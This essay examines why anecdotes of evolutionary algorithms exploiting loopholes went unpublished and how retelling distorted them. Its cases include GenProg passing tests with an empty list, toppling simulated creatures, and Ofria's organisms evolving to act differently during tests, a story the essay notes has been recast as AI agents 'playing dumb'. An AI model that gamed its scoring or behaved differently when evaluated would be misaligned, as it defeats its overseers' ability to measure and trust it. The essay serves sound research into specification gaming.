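# Untold loopholes: why stories of evolution outwitting its designers stayed out of print in evolutionary computation

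## Evolutionary algorithms and the loopholes they find

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that improves candidate solutions to a problem by repeatedly copying them, varying the copies and selecting the better ones. Evolutionary computation is the field of designing, studying and applying these programs. Its researchers have used them to design telescope lenses, robot gaits and electronic circuits and to repair faulty software. Some biologists use the same methods to run experiments on evolution itself. Digital evolution is any evolution that takes place in a computer, including both of these uses.

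People who work with evolutionary algorithms have long told one another about results that scored very well but were useless. A simulated creature that should have jumped grew into a motionless tower, and a program that should have sorted numbers printed nothing. Most of these stories stayed inside laboratories and conferences until *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (preprint 2018, journal article 2020), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collected 32 anecdotes of evolutionary surprise, many of them of this kind. To ask why the stories went unpublished for so long, and whether that did any harm, one first needs to know how a useless result can earn a high score.

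### How a run works

Suppose an engineer wants a stable gait for a legged robot, an example that Lehman and colleagues also use. The engineer first decides how to represent a gait, perhaps as a list of numbers that set the timing and force of each leg. The algorithm then creates a population of such lists, often at random. A fitness function automatically scores each candidate to decide which ones reproduce. An obvious choice of score here is the distance the robot walks before it falls. Selection favours the candidates that went farthest, and the algorithm copies them into the next generation with some variation. Mutation changes a few numbers at random, and crossover joins part of one parent to part of another. The algorithm scores the new generation and repeats the process until some candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

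A run is one execution of this loop, from starting population to final result. Almost every step involves chance, so two runs with identical settings can produce quite different results, and researchers usually repeat a run many times.

The engineer's idea of walking enters this loop only through the fitness function. If another behaviour carries the robot farther than walking does, selection will favour that behaviour.

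GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty computer programs, uses the same loop. The user supplies a program with a bug and a set of tests, including some that the program passes and at least one that it fails because of the bug. According to Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *GenProg*, the system builds a population of variants of the faulty program. Each mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps it with another statement, with equal probability. GenProg only rearranges, copies and removes statements that the program already contains, and it focuses mutations on those the program executes during the failing test. It gives a fitness of zero to variants that do not compile or that pass no test, and discards them. Variants that pass more tests are more likely to become parents. The run stops when a variant passes every test or when the run reaches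 a preset limit.

Researchers often evolve in simulation because scoring candidates in the real world can be slow and can damage equipment. For example, evolving a population of 300 robot controllers for 100 generations, with a ten-second trial for each candidate, takes 30,000 trials and 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days of uninterrupted robot time. That excludes the time needed to pick the robot up after falls and replace broken legs. A simulator, a program that calculates how the robot would move, often runs much faster than real time and can't damage the robot. But as Lehman and colleagues point out, physics simulations rarely match the real world exactly, and selection can amplify a small flaw in the simulated physics if that flaw raises the score.

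### What counts as a loophole

A loophole is a way to score well without doing what the designer wanted. A loophole can arise because the fitness function doesn't capture the designer's intention, or because there is a bug in the simulator or in the test that produces the score.

Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures, made of blocks, that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally the result was a tall, static tower, whose centre of gravity was already high. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, which a tower could not raise by standing still. Some of the new creatures were again extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times better. They consisted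 of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Each kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, so that the foot, its lowest block, swung high into the air. The simulated physics worked correctly in both experiments, but neither score measured jumping as Krcah had intended.

Nick Cheney and colleagues met the other kind of loophole, a flaw in the simulator, when they evolved soft robots built from many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how small its time steps had to be, and used longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced some bodies with only a few cells, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps without the simulator registering a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which gave the robots free energy, and they vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. The goal was reasonable, so the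 researchers fixed the simulator by increasing damping at ground contact, raising the minimum body size and changing the calculation of the time step.

The two sources can overlap, because in some experiments the simulator is the fitness function. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied a well-tested model of the forces between them. The algorithm achieved very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point in space. One could call that an incomplete score or a defect in the physics model. Lehman and colleagues classify it as a misspecified fitness function, though the physicists responded by patching the model. A second run then violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

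Not every odd result is a loophole. While testing a platform for distributed evolution, Babak Hodjat obtained solutions to a signal-routing problem that seemed to contain too few rules to work. He and his colleagues suspected an exploit, so they checked one of these solutions on every possible input, and it was right each time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them. Since a solution can look odd and still do what the designer wanted, Hodjat's team had to test it against the purpose of the task.

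A bug alone does not make a loophole either. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target in midair, when evolution suddenly began taking five times as long. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers still reached the target by turning the elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole arm round. Lehman and colleagues group this case with the exploited simulator bugs, since it too exposed a fault in the code, but this fault made the task harder and did not raise any controller's score.

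Some runs simply fail. Le Goues and colleagues ran GenProg 100 times on each of 16 programs and report an average success rate of 77 per cent, with a rate as low as 7 per cent for one program. The other trials ended without a variant that passed all the tests. Researchers can see this kind of failure in the scores they normally check, but they can't detect a loophole that way, because a solution that exploits one scores well, often perfectly. Krcah, for example, found his toppling poles by looking at them.

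These distinctions depend on what the designer wanted, which designers do not always state. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. Lehman and colleagues count it among the valid solutions, which is fair given how the task was scored, but an engineer who had meant to put the design on a thousand chips would call it a loophole. In the same collection, they judge an evolved lens system more harshly. It met the formal specification and beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one lens was over 20 metres thick, probably because no one had thought it necessary to limit the thickness.

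### The empty list

The best-known GenProg loophole appeared when MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried the system on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a keynote by one of GenProg's developers, describes the tests as a check that the output is in sorted order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passes that check because an empty list has no items out of order.

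Weimer describes the check only in words, so the formula here is an illustration. For an output a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, D is the number of positions i from 1 to n − 1 at which aᵢ > aᵢ₊₁, meaning that a number is larger than the one after it. A lower D is better, and the test passes when D = 0.

Suppose a program must sort the list 3, 1, 4, 2. If it returns the list unchanged, the output has two faults, because 3 comes directly before 1 and 4 directly before 2. The output 1, 3, 4, 2 has one fault, and the correct output, 1, 2, 3, 4, has none.

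An empty list has no pairs of neighbours to compare, so its D is 0. The empty list therefore ties with the correct answer and scores better than the program that was one fault away from correct. Logicians call this vacuous truth, meaning that a statement about every member of an empty collection holds because no member exists to contradict it.

A nearly working program will fail on some lists, but one that always returns nothing will pass on every list if the tests check only order. Adding more inputs would therefore not have helped. The designers needed to check something else about the output.

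A first idea is to demand as many numbers in the output as in the input. That rules out the empty list, which has zero where it should have four. It does not rule out 1, 1, 1, 1, which has the right length and no number larger than its successor. A better test counts items that are missing from the output and items that should not be there. Call that number M and add it to D:

| Output for the input 3, 1, 4, 2 | D: neighbours out of order | M: missing or surplus items | D + M |
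|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| empty list | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the correct answer now scores zero, whatever the input, because a list that contains exactly the input's items and has no neighbours out of order is the sorted input. Under D alone, a mutation that threw away the whole output scored better than the nearly working program, but under D + M it raises the total from 1 to 4, so selection works against it.

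A program that prints 1, 2, 3, 4 regardless of its input would still pass this single test. More inputs do help here, because given 9, 7, the program's output would be missing two items and have four extra. Weimer reports that more tests did yield a better repair in the Lincoln Laboratory case, and he recommends that anyone writing tests for such a tool ask, "Can the empty program pass it?" No finite set of tests closes every loophole. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, describe this difficulty as a major focus of later work on program repair.

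GenProg also exploited a loophole of the other kind. In some trials on the PHP language, the software that ran the tests and the GenProg code wrapped around it interpreted a program's exit status, the number a program returns when it stops, in different ways. A crash therefore registered as a pass, and GenProg's repair was a program that always crashed. The tests may have been sensible, and improving them would not have fixed the fault.

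### Four claims

Lehman and colleagues attach an argument to their anecdotes, and it contains several claims that call for different evidence.

Experienced researchers judge that loopholes, where what they selected for differs from what they meant to select for, are "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". Measuring how often loopholes occur would require counting both the runs that had them and all runs.

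They also claim that most of these stories spread only by word of mouth, as laughs in research groups and comic relief in talks. They are not quite consistent about how much went unpublished. In the introduction they acknowledge that some unexpected results had reached print, but in the discussion they describe the phenomenon as "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". The weaker claim, that most of the stories went unpublished, is the one worth testing.

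They argue that the norms of scientific reporting kept the stories out of print. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists consider it outside the bounds of their work. The surprising result usually had no bearing on the research question or interfered with answering it. By convention, articles also present the final, successful experiments as if the researchers had run no others, and reviewers often enforce this. There are other possible explanations. Researchers may have been embarrassed, or may have thought a bug was no longer interesting once they had fixed it.

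The remaining claim is that leaving these cases unpublished held back systematic study, meaning work that names the phenomenon, counts cases against a known total and compares conditions. Lehman and colleagues don't go quite that far. They write that word of mouth fails to inform the field "in a lasting and stable way", and that researchers treated the results as obstacles when they deserved study in their own right. The further step, that this kept research from happening, is the hardest to check because it depends on what the field would have done if the cases had been in print.

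## How the stories passed from person to person

The claim that loophole stories spread by word of mouth is hard to check because conversations leave few records. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who told the stories themselves and described doing so years later.

An anecdote is an account of a single event, told without the data needed to check it or to estimate how often such events happen. It is first-hand if the teller took part in the experiment. Laboratory folklore is the anecdotes that a research group keeps repeating, including to members who joined long after the events.

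Lehman and colleagues call the habit an oral tradition, although researchers also showed slides and video clips, and sometimes used the stories to argue in written replies to reviewers. It was oral in that the explanation came from a particular person on a particular occasion, and a hearer who wanted it again had to ask someone. A viewer can make little sense of a clip of a block creature falling on its face until somebody explains that the score was average speed. A journal article keeps the explanation with the result, so a stranger can find both twenty years later.

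### Lab meetings at Michigan State

The fullest description comes from Jeff Clune, one of the organisers of the 2018 collection, in an interview with the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2018). Clune did his doctorate in a digital evolution laboratory at Michigan State University. Its meetings were mainly detailed discussions of research questions, but he recalls that speakers would regularly break off to mention something funny that had happened during the setup of the experiments.

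One of these stories came from Clune's adviser, Charles Ofria. Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete, and that copy faster if they perform certain tasks. He wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, which meant blocking the mutations that made them copy faster. So he set the system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete any mutant that was faster than its parent. The rates should never have risen, but after staying flat for a while they began to climb.

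Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they appeared slow in the test but copied quickly everywhere else. He then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment, but copying rates still climbed because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that made them faster. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

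Clune's spoken version is much shorter and gives the organisms dialogue. In it, they realise that a good result will get them killed, and one decides, "I'm just going to play stupid." The programs had no such thoughts, but a listener grasps the point in seconds and can retell it the same day.

After Ofria told a particularly good story at the laboratory, another member, Elizabeth Ostrowski, suggested that they write these stories down. The story was probably this one, since Clune elsewhere calls it the anecdote that launched the whole paper. Clune says her offhand remark stayed with him. Lehman and colleagues credit it as the origin of their article and place it more than a decade earlier. Members of the laboratory evidently thought the stories worth keeping, but they went on telling them for ten years without writing them down, until the organisers sent out a call for anecdotes. The two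 accounts of Ostrowski's suggestion agree, but both come from the same small group of people.

### Conferences, talks and outtakes

When Clune began going to conferences, he found that researchers outside Michigan State had such stories too, both in digital evolution and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He says they traded the stories "over beers or at the water cooler". Nobody checked them, and he compares them to a fisherman's tale in which the size of the fish may be exaggerated.

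Lars Risan's *Artificial Life* (1997), an anthropologist's account of the eight months he spent among researchers at the University of Sussex in 1994, supports this picture of a scattered field held together by informal contact. Artificial life is the study of man-made systems, usually computer programs and robots, that behave in some ways like living things, and it overlaps heavily with digital evolution. Risan found its researchers spread over universities in Europe, North America and Japan. They kept in touch mainly by email and met a couple of times a year at international conferences. At Sussex the core was an evolutionary robotics group of three, with four or five other researchers and 10 to 20 doctoral students more or less involved. The people Risan thanks include Adrian Thompson, whose evolved circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory.

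The field was so small that a good story told at one conference could reach many of the people likely to need it, but it was much less likely to reach anyone outside it. Lehman and colleagues complain that, because only practitioners heard the stories, many natural scientists have no idea how lifelike digital organisms can be.

Speakers also told the stories as comic relief in talks, according to Lehman and colleagues, who give no examples. Such jokes are usually lost unless the talk has a published text. Westley Weimer's 2013 keynote has one, so the story of the program that returned an empty list was in print five years before the collection.

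Film was more durable. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a narrated film of just over four minutes, shows creatures made of blocks that Sims evolved to swim, walk, jump, follow a target and compete for a cube. On the film's web page, Sims directs visitors to "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes in which the creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

Lehman and colleagues describe several of Sims's failures. When he scored creatures on land by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel farther, so he had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed. When he selected for jumping, some creatures touched two corners of their own bodies together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Viewers can replay an outtake like this instead of relying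 on someone's memory, but it shows only one creature, and they can't tell from it how many runs went the same way.

People who watch such films seem to supply the story themselves. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in *The Power of Simulation*, describes audiences at Sims's main film cheering the winners, urging on the losers and laughing at the hapless. Even viewers who knew they were watching a computer program's output credited the creatures with motives. Hayles does not say that these audiences were researchers, so her evidence concerns how readily people make stories out of evolved behaviour.

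She also cites Joan Lucariello's work on what prompts young children to invent stories. One child heard about a girl called Mary who cried when she saw her birthday cake and tipped a glass of water over the candles. The child explained that Mary's mother had not let her wear the dress she wanted. Unexpected actions like Mary's prompted the most stories. Hayles uses this finding to explain why viewers turn strange-looking blocks into familiar characters. It fits loopholes at least as well, because a listener who hears that a creature bred to walk has toppled over wants to know why.

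The researchers used this language knowingly. Risan noticed that those at Sussex put quotation marks around words such as "brain" when writing about robots, and sometimes drew them in the air when speaking.

Stefan Helmreich studied a neighbouring community, mainly at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. His book *Silicon Second Nature* and his Stanford dissertation, *Anthropology Inside and Outside the Looking-Glass Worlds of Artificial Life* (1995), deal with what artificial-life researchers believed about life and computers. Risan's subject was similarly broad, and neither anthropologist set out to follow stories about failed runs. Their work shows that the community existed and, in Risan's case, how its members kept in touch. Inman Harvey, one of the researchers Risan studied, vouches for Risan's account in a foreword.

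The evidence for this storytelling is mainly what the 2018 authors remember. More than 50 people signed the statement that most of the anecdotes had spread only by word of mouth, which is much better evidence than one person's memory. However, they became co-authors by sending in a story, so researchers without one are missing. Clune and his fellow organiser Dusan Misevic, who supply most of the detail, also came from the same laboratory, and its meetings may have been unusually rich in anecdotes.

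### Uses of a story

A newcomer to evolutionary computation tends to read a high score as success. Clune says that people who work with these algorithms every day develop "an instinct for how evolution is going to misbehave", and a story can pass on part of that instinct to someone who has not yet lost time to a loophole. For example, in 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Suspicious, he checked the evolutionary algorithm and found no bug. He then found that in the simulator, very large braking forces exceeded the biggest number the program could store and rolled over to zero. A force of zero meant no strain on aircraft or pilot, so these solutions received a perfect score.

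Anyone who remembers that story has reason to be wary when a hard problem is solved too easily. Lehman and colleagues draw similar advice from their anecdotes, recommending that researchers regularly look at the evolved solutions, not only their scores, and search a new set-up for exploits before evolution finds them. They do not measure whether people who have heard the stories make fewer mistakes, and they concede that experienced researchers still get comical results when they start using an unfamiliar simulator.

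Other trades also teach through stories. In *Talking about Machines* (1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr described photocopier technicians who told one another war stories about difficult repairs and used them to diagnose faults that the manuals did not cover. Two technicians may meet the same fault in the same model of copier, so one can use the repair from the other's story. But Feldt's overflow was specific to his simulator, and a listener working on robot gaits could learn little from it except to be suspicious of their own simulator.

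The stories also attracted people to the field. Clune says that evolution's capacity to surprise inspired many in the field, that some chose the work because of it, and that anecdotes often revealed it. In the same interview, one of the authors compares the morning after an overnight run to opening a present. This is plausible, but it comes from people who stayed, so it leaves out any student who heard that evolution wrecks experiments and chose another subject.

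Researchers also told the stories to defend their field. Lehman and colleagues report that biologists often dismissed digital evolution because "it is only a simulation", usually in conversation or in reviews of papers. The objection mattered because, as Helmreich's dissertation records, artificial-life researchers held that life is a property of how matter is organised, and that it therefore made sense to model life in a computer. Clune says that people also ask him all the time how a program can surprise the person who wrote it.

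Loophole stories answer Clune's doubters well. Ofria wrote the rules of his system and built a filter to stop one outcome, but he got that outcome anyway, twice, without having written it in. The stories answer the biologists' objection less well. A creature thrown into the air by an error in the collision code shows that its designer did not control the result, but it also shows how far the simulated world departs from the real one, which is roughly what the sceptic suspected. It helps more when evolution in a computer arrives at something biologists already know from nature. But neither kind of story carried much weight in a dispute. Lehman and colleagues admit that such arguments "lack teeth" while they rest on oral tradition, since a sceptical reviewer has nothing to look up.

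### Artefact or finding

Conversation could also settle whether an odd result was worth reporting. As a master's student, Antoine Frénoy worked with Aevol, a program that simulates organisms with DNA-like genomes. The organisms could secrete a molecule that helped all their neighbours but reduced the producer's own fitness. Frénoy and his colleagues first kept this penalty small so that secretion would evolve, then increased it to see whether secretion would disappear. Most populations soon lost their secretion genes, but some never did, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population.

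Frénoy examined the surviving genomes by hand and found that secretion genes often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism. The same stretch of DNA encoded both, with the second gene on the opposite strand or starting at a different point in the sequence. A mutation that disabled secretion was therefore likely to damage metabolism too, and selection removed the organisms that carried it. Frénoy had never heard of overlapping genes and took them for an uninteresting artefact of Aevol until he presented the result at a lab meeting. Colleagues there told him that such genes exist in nature and that biologists do not fully understand how selection acts on them. Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic published the work in 2013.

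Misevic tells the same episode on the podcast as an anecdote that did get into a paper, because he and his colleagues reported the failed expectation along with the discovery. He mentions puzzling over the populations for many months, but not the lab meeting. The collection's version includes the meeting and has a first-hand source, since Frénoy co-authored the collection.

A second reversal came from the same program, Aevol, which Carole Knibbe had built with Guillaume Beslon to study how genes come to be arranged in order. Her doctoral results were not standing up to statistical tests. She met the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor and told him that the only clear pattern was that genome size varied with mutation rate, in both the coding and non-coding parts, and that this was surely trivial. Duret replied that the non-coding part was "a scoop", because existing theory predicted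 the relation only for the coding part. The conversation started a line of research that led to a general mathematical model of genome size.

Formal review also sometimes brought out results that the people who ran the experiment had not noticed. Reviewers of a paper by Misevic, Ofria and Richard Lenski on sexual reproduction in digital organisms noticed that some of the data fell into two clusters. The researchers investigated and found that some populations had kept genomes of about the original 50 instructions while others had roughly doubled theirs. A mutation had made the organisms' copying loop check for the end of the genome only after every second instruction. If a genome had an odd number of instructions, the loop could miss the end and copy the whole genome again.

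In Frénoy's and Knibbe's cases, it took someone who knew the biology to see that a supposed artefact or triviality mattered. A loophole in a simulator had no natural counterpart for a colleague to recognise, so researchers usually laughed, fixed the bug and ran the experiment again. They would have done the same with a real discovery that nobody present recognised, and there is no way to know how often that happened.

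## How retelling changes a story

Lehman and colleagues wanted the stories written down because oral tradition is "prone to error and outright loss". Loss is hard to demonstrate because nobody can cite a story that everyone has forgotten. Lehman and colleagues can say only that some anecdotes have probably already been lost as researchers retire. Error is easier to test where one person wrote a story down and another told it aloud, because a reader can compare the two versions.

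The 2018 interview with Software Engineering Daily allows that comparison for several stories. The guests, Lehman, Clune and Misevic, had organised the written collection, and the interviewer had read it, so each retelling was only a step or two from a written text. A story that had circulated at conferences for twenty years might have passed through dozens of people.

### Playing dead

At least five versions of Charles Ofria's experiment exist, and the longest is the one in the collection, retold in the last section. Ofria ran the experiment in Avida, a system that gives its digital organisms numbers and rewards certain calculations with them. He wanted to study robustness, the capacity to withstand harmful mutations, by itself, so he tried to filter out mutants that copied themselves faster. The mutants evaded his filter twice, first by halting when they received the test's fixed numbers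 and then, after he randomised the numbers, by doing the rewarded calculations only some of the time. He finally stopped them by tracking copying rates along lines of descent.

The filter deleted the fast mutants that ran normally on the test numbers and left the ones that halted on them, so no organism needed to know what a test was.

In the second round, mutants passed the test by chance. A mutant that did a rewarded calculation nine times in ten would pass only one test in ten, but would then copy quickly most of the time. Tracking descent worked because it did not depend on how a mutant behaved in one isolated test.

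Experimenters can learn from this account that organisms can evolve a special response to a test that always looks the same, and that a single trial can miss behaviour that comes and goes.

In Clune's spoken version, the organisms fail the test on purpose. He doesn't mention the fixed numbers, so a listener can't tell how the programs distinguished the test from the rest of their environment, or what Ofria should have changed. He also leaves out the second round and the final fix. In his version, the system also puts the parent back in place of a deleted mutant, a step that Lehman and colleagues do not describe.

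An earlier printed version lacks the same ending, so speech alone does not explain the omission. Carl Zimmer (2005) visited the Michigan State laboratory for *Discover* and told the Ofria story near the end of his article, 13 years before the collection appeared. In his account, Ofria wanted to see what would happen if he stopped the organisms from adapting, and they evolved to recognise the test by its numbers. Zimmer includes the fixed numbers that Clune left out, but omits the randomised inputs and the tracking of descent. He closes with Ofria saying he can control anything in Avida, "except I can't get them to stop adapting."

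That contradicts the 2018 account, in which Ofria got them to stop. Perhaps he had not yet found the fix in the spring of 2005, or he or Zimmer left it out because the story ends better without it. Someone who read only *Discover* would conclude that nobody can block adaptation in such a system, even though the collection describes how to do it.

The accounts also differ on smaller details. Zimmer says the organisms stopped processing numbers when they recognised the test, while Lehman and colleagues say they stopped copying themselves. Writing in 2005, Zimmer places the experiment "not long ago". Lehman and colleagues connect it with research for which they cite a 2001 paper. In 2018, Clune dated the anecdote to about ten years earlier, which is too late, because *Discover* had already described the experiment in May 2005.

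Later writers have taken the story further from Ofria's purpose. On his website, Luke Muehlhauser uses it as proof that something people had called unrealistic even for a very advanced AI had already happened. He writes that Ofria wanted to limit the organisms' replication rate, but Ofria held the rate down in order to study robustness. Founding Fuel's *When AI Cheats Its Creators* describes AI agents that slowed their replication during tests and sped up afterwards, and says that a team at MIT observed this in May 2024. It does not name Ofria, so the connection is an inference from the nearly identical plot. A writer who read the story in a recent article could easily have mistaken the article's date for the experiment's.

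The joke hardly changed through these retellings. In 2005 Ofria already had the organisms saying "Let's play dead". In the collection's heading they learn to play dumb, Clune has one of them decide to play stupid, and Founding Fuel uses the phrase "Playing Dumb to Survive". The catchphrase was easier to remember than the fixed inputs that made the trick possible.

### The wrong board game

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate course on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. For the final project, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most wrote conventional programs that searched through possible moves. One entry used a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, evolved with a method that researchers had earlier applied to the game Othello.

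The network took in the state of the board and put out the coordinates of its next move. Its designer used exponential output units to cover a wide range of coordinates. With the natural exponential, such a unit turns an internal value of 5 into about 148 and one of 14 into about 1.2 million, so a modest change inside the network can send a move extremely far away. The network evolved to open with a very distant move, which won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the new piece, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

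A rough calculation shows why the programs crashed. Suppose a program stores every square of the smallest rectangle that holds all the pieces. If one piece is a million squares from the others both across and up, the rectangle has about a trillion squares. At one byte per square, it takes up about a terabyte, far more than a student's computer could hold in 1997.

In the interview, Clune tells this story as a game of connect four but keeps the enormous board. Connect four is normally played in an upright frame of seven columns and six rows, where each piece falls to the lowest free place in its column, so nobody can play a piece a million squares away. A listener would notice the contradiction only by picturing the game. Clune also has evolutionary algorithms playing one another, though most of the real opponents were ordinary search programs, and he adds a clock, so the crashed opponent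 loses by failing to answer in time. The published transcript adds another error, printing "relational algorithms" where Clune almost certainly said "evolutionary".

The clock changes the explanation a little. Lehman and colleagues classify the story as evolution exposing a bug, in this case in how the other programs handled memory. Clune offers it as an example of a badly chosen score, because the organisers thought they knew how to measure success in a game but counted an opponent that didn't respond as beaten. Both readings are fair, since the tournament did award a win for a crash, but a student would respond to the first by checking the code and to the second by changing the rules.

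### A flip nobody asked for

The interviewer made a more serious mistake about Karl Sims's falling creatures, which were supposed to travel over land but gained speed by toppling and somersaulting.

A simplified case shows why height helped. If a rigid rod of height H tips over around its foot, its centre moves H/2 horizontally. Averaged over the ten seconds of Sims's trials, that is a speed of H/20, so a ten-metre rod scores half a metre per second without any means of moving itself, and a rod twice as tall scores twice as much. A somersault at the end of the fall adds distance. Sims's settling period worked because a tower had already fallen before he began to measure.

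The interviewer opened the programme by asking listeners to imagine an algorithm trying to evolve a creature that can do a front flip. He said the creature grew very tall and flipped over as it fell, instead of developing the springy legs or strong muscles one would expect. He repeated the story during the conversation, where the creature was supposed to learn to somersault efficiently and fell over "instead of jumping". None of his three guests corrected him. Misevic, who answered next, spoke generally about being careful what one selects for.

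The mention of jumping suggests where the error came from. In the collection, Sims's creatures come immediately before Peter Krcah's, which were supposed to jump but toppled head first from the top of a long pole. The interviewer seems to have merged the two stories and mistaken the somersault, the most striking movement in both, for the goal.

This ruins the example by removing the loophole. If the researcher had wanted a flip, a tall creature that falls head over heels would have given him one by a simple and rather elegant method. It would count as a legitimate surprise, an unexpected solution that meets the designer's purpose. The interviewer still found the story hilarious, and presumably his audience did too.

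The interviewer had said at the start that he enjoyed the paper, so his error came directly from a printed text. Still, because the paper is in print, anyone who doubts his version can look up what Sims scored.

### Which changes alter the lesson

Most of these changes fall into a few kinds. A swapped detail replaces one name, place, date or object with another. A lost sequel leaves out a later part of the story, usually the part where the first repair failed or a later one worked. A reversed goal presents the behaviour the researcher was trying to get rid of as the one the researcher wanted.

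| Change in the retelling | Kind | Does the lesson hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Five-in-a-row becomes connect four | Swapped detail | Yes, but the story is harder to look up |
| Ofria's experiment apparently moves to MIT in 2024 | Swapped detail | Yes, but an old result looks new |
| Ofria's random inputs and final fix disappear | Lost sequel | Partly: the warning remains without the remedy |
| Ofria's aim becomes a limit on copying | Changed goal, not reversed | Yes, because halting in the test defeats that aim too |
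| Sims's aim becomes a flip | Reversed goal | No, because falling over now achieves the aim |

The two changed goals have different effects because anyone can check whether the evolved behaviour would satisfy the goal as the teller states it. If it would, either the teller has the goal wrong or the story was never about a loophole.

Clune's omission of the fixed test numbers fits none of these kinds, because he replaced nothing and the numbers belong to the middle of the story. The omission is a greater loss to a researcher than the change of board game, because using fixed numbers was the mistake that others could avoid repeating.

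Retelling can also add true detail. Antoine Cully, Clune and their colleagues evolved gaits for a six-legged robot and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They expected to find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but evolution produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Clune tells this accurately in the interview and adds that the team almost left that case out of the search, and that the first author, seeing a result there, assumed he had a bug and would have to repeat weeks of experiments. Neither detail is in the collection. Clune had worked on that project, but he hadn't taken part in the tic-tac-toe tournament, and the Ofria story was his adviser's.

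That pattern is what one would expect, but a few stories from one interview cannot establish it. Clune and the interviewer both told the story of the empty list accurately, though neither had been involved. Taking part does not guarantee accuracy either, since Ofria himself talked to Zimmer. The comparison does support the charge that retelling is prone to error, but it gives no error rate, because the cases above are interesting mainly for their discrepancies. Some of the errors were introduced in magazines and on websites, so the charge applies to casual retelling in general more than to speech in particular.

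### Stories without a witness

Ofria can say which version of his story is right, but nobody can do that for the best-known cautionary tale about neural networks. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to spot tanks in photographs, and the network learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the pictures with tanks and those without were taken in different weather. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, arranged the known versions by decade and found that almost every detail varies, including the nationality of the tanks, the landscape, the number of photographs and whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed. Katherine Hayles told it with plywood tanks. The citations go back no further than sources such as a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which calls the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he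 retold the story in a book the same year. Gwern thinks the story most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, about half a century earlier, he had heard a talk on a tank-detecting network and suggested that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone ever showed he was right. Laveen Kanal, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963, remembered that his method did well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would have kept any rebuttal out of print. Gwern concludes that the story as usually told is not real.

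Two accounts of evolved creatures exploiting calculation errors may describe separate incidents, or a single incident that changed in retelling. Lehman and colleagues report that some of Sims's swimming creatures exploited his simulator's simple method of calculating motion in small steps. Its errors grew when a body part moved fast, so creatures that twitched small parts rapidly gained free energy and swam at great speed. Gwern quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis on early walking machines, evolved on a supercomputer called the Connection Machine, that took advantage of an obscure rounding error in the hardware, and connects the remark with Sims's work. If the two accounts describe the same incident, swimming was changed to walking and a programmer's crude approximation to a fault in a chip. The difference would matter to anyone building a simulator, who could fix the approximation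 by choosing a better method of calculation but might never think to look for a hardware fault.

### Tracing an anecdote to its source

Gwern's search and the cases above suggest a procedure.

1. **Collect the versions and put them in order of date.** Note for each who is telling the story, whether that person took part, and where he or she got it. Several versions that go back to the same teller count as one piece of evidence. However many websites repeat the Ofria story, they add nothing to what Ofria reported.

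2. **Follow every citation until it ends.** A trail that ends with the person who ran the experiment gives a first-hand account. One that ends with somebody who "heard" the story, or in a textbook without a reference, leaves the origin open.

3. **Use the earliest dated version to rule out false origins.** Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, found a military collection of images that looked like the source of the tank story, then had to reject it because the story was already in print in 1992. By the same reasoning, if the MIT story of 2024 is the Ofria story, Zimmer's article rules out its date.

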